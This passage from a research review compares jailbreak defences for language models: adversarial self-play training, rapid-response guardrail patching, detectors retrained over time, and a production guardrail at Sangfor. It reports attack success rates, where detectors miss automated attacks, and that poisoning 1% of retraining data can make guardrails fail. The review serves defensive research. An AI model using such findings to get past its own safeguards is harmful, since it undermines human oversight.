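| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-play, one model | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| GRPO, equal-sized attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, attacker twice the size | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

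The last column covers harmless requests that look harmful. AdvGame is the safest by a wide margin, but it refuses nearly one in five of these requests.

The figures for the two older methods come from Paulus and colleagues, and they don't match what Liu and colleagues reported for their 7-billion-weight model, which answered 96.0% of the harmless requests and had an attack success rate of 22.2% on DAN. The two teams may have tested different versions. Either way, the ranking is less certain than it looks in the table.

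Bullwinkel and colleagues also varied how often the two sides take turns. The WildJailbreak success rate was 22.9% when the sides switched after every step and 21.8% when they switched after every ten, a smaller gap than the five to seven points between separate runs. Starting with an untrained attacker raised the rate to 32.1%, but that result comes from only three runs with a spread of 17 points. The attacker's skill seems to matter more than how often the two sides switch.

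Their attacker gradually settled on a narrow set of approaches, which they suspect is why the defender did poorly on DAN. They tested the defender only on existing prompt collections, and nobody ran new attacks on the finished model.

In all three projects the defender stops changing when training ends, so these gains, like PeerAiD's, come from better training of a fixed model.

*DARWIN* (2026) applies the same approach to a guardrail, training it continuously against an evolving attacker, and reports that it caught 95.0% of unsafe prompts on average across nine benchmarks. This figure means little without the rate of false alarms, because a guardrail that blocked everything would catch 100%.

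### Patching a guardrail after one example

Rapid retraining is meant to limit how long each successful attack keeps working. There is good reason to expect that some attacks will succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against attacks designed for each one, and the attacks defeated most of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) puts the success rates of those attacks at over 90%.

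*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work. It assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak, even if too late to block the answer. A language model then writes up to 1,000 variations on that one example, each asking for something different, and the operator uses them to update the defence.

They compared five ways to update, including text filters and a warning added to each prompt. Fine-tuning the guardrail worked best. Given one example of each of six kinds of attack, it cut the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of unseen altered versions by 93.6%. They set the guardrail's threshold so that it refused harmless prompts about as rarely as before.

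The variations accounted for most of the drop in attack success. The average success rate across both tests was 12% with no variations and about 1.3% with the full number.

These percentages are relative reductions, so a determined attacker can still have a fair chance of success. If altered attacks had succeeded half the time before the update, they would succeed 3.2% of the time after it. An attacker who made 22 independent attempts would then have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

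This defence does change after deployment, at least in simulation. But Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks themselves, to stand in for what attackers might do next, and nobody searched for weaknesses in the updated guardrail. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design attacks around it, and leave this to later research. They also warn that rapid response suits harms that build up over many exchanges, since a patch comes too late if a single answer can do great damage.

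### A frozen detector against the same detector, updated

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, ran part of the comparison missing for image classifiers. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. They froze one copy and retrained another every week on the new prompts, using labels from the previous week's version, which in effect acted as the teacher.

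With a threshold that flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000, the frozen detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the updated one caught 99.7%. In the last month, the frozen detector caught 94.5%, while the updated one still caught 99.7%. Retraining once a month was enough to achieve this, and retraining on human labels worked no better than retraining on the detector's own.

Self-teaching needs a good start, however. When the first detector had only a week of labelled data, the results looked like this, with three false alarms per 1,000 harmless prompts:

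| Retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Every month | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every week | 97.3% | 99.8% |

A weak teacher that updated monthly gained almost nothing from all that retraining.

This is good evidence that a guardrail should keep learning as people's prompts change, but weaker evidence that doing so makes it harder to attack, because Piet and colleagues assume that nobody adapts to the detector. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks also come from one public website. They were sampled day by day according to their popularity, so the same ones recur with different requests attached, which probably makes it easier for the detector to label its own data.

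The updated detector caught only 9% and 12% of the prompts from two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data. A separate monitor caught 40% and 59%. It tests whether a prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful requests, and doesn't rely on how the prompt looks.

Training a detector on its own labels might also make it vulnerable to Hoang and colleagues' attack, which feeds a system's mistakes back to it.

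### Six rounds in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor has been updating in live use since April 2026. Each round starts when staff confirm a threat that the current version missed. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the system keeps those that the current version gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easy ones. It then trains a new guardrail from the same base model on everything kept so far.

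The scores below are $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $R$ is the percentage of harmful prompts that were blocked and $P$ is the percentage of blocked prompts that were harmful. A perfect score is 100.

| Threat that started the round | Original guardrail | Version just before | Version just after | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new style of disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
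| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second new style of disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Third new style of disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each round of updates fixed its target problem, and later rounds didn't undo the repair, but earlier rounds helped little against new threats. After five rounds, the guardrail scored 68.7 on the sixth threat, compared with 58.0 for the never-updated version. Across the table, earlier updates improved the score on a new threat by 3 to 11 points, while the update aimed at that threat added 11 to 74.

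The original guardrail was bound to score badly here, because the list included only threats that the live guardrail had missed. Its scores on six general benchmarks were much closer to the sixth version's, within about three points.

Sangfor's system also has the check that the poisoning studies left out. A new version goes live only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier one. The system compares each version with the previous one, so a slow decline over many rounds could go undetected, though there is no sign of one in these six rounds.

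An update also depends on detecting the problem. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that updates itself when it detects unusual prompts, and reports perfect results on ten kinds of attack after training on each. In Ming and colleagues' tests, the guardrail scored only 18.8 on misinformation about territory because those prompts looked ordinary and never triggered an update.

### When attackers respond to the update

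None of these retraining studies had an attacker examine each new version and build new attacks against it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers guardrails built for production use, warns that developers who test updates only on synthetic attacks can overfit to them. It says people still need to attack the system regularly.

Attackers can target the retraining itself, as they did with image classifiers. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses rapid response in its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for its more capable models. It also reports that an attacker who corrupts 1% of the retraining data can make this kind of guardrail block harmless prompts or miss harmful ones. Partly for this reason, Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each threat.

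Sangfor's guardrail is in live use, so real attackers can try each new version. In about two months, the system dealt with 14 of the 15 new threats that needed a response. Ming and colleagues don't report how often attacks succeeded, but each repair took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. Over 14 threats, that adds up to 9 to 14 days of known weaknesses instead of 23 to 53. The true exposure was longer, because these times start only when staff begin to confirm a threat, and the system's automatic search for new kinds of harm raises no alarm until it has found at least 30 similar conversations.
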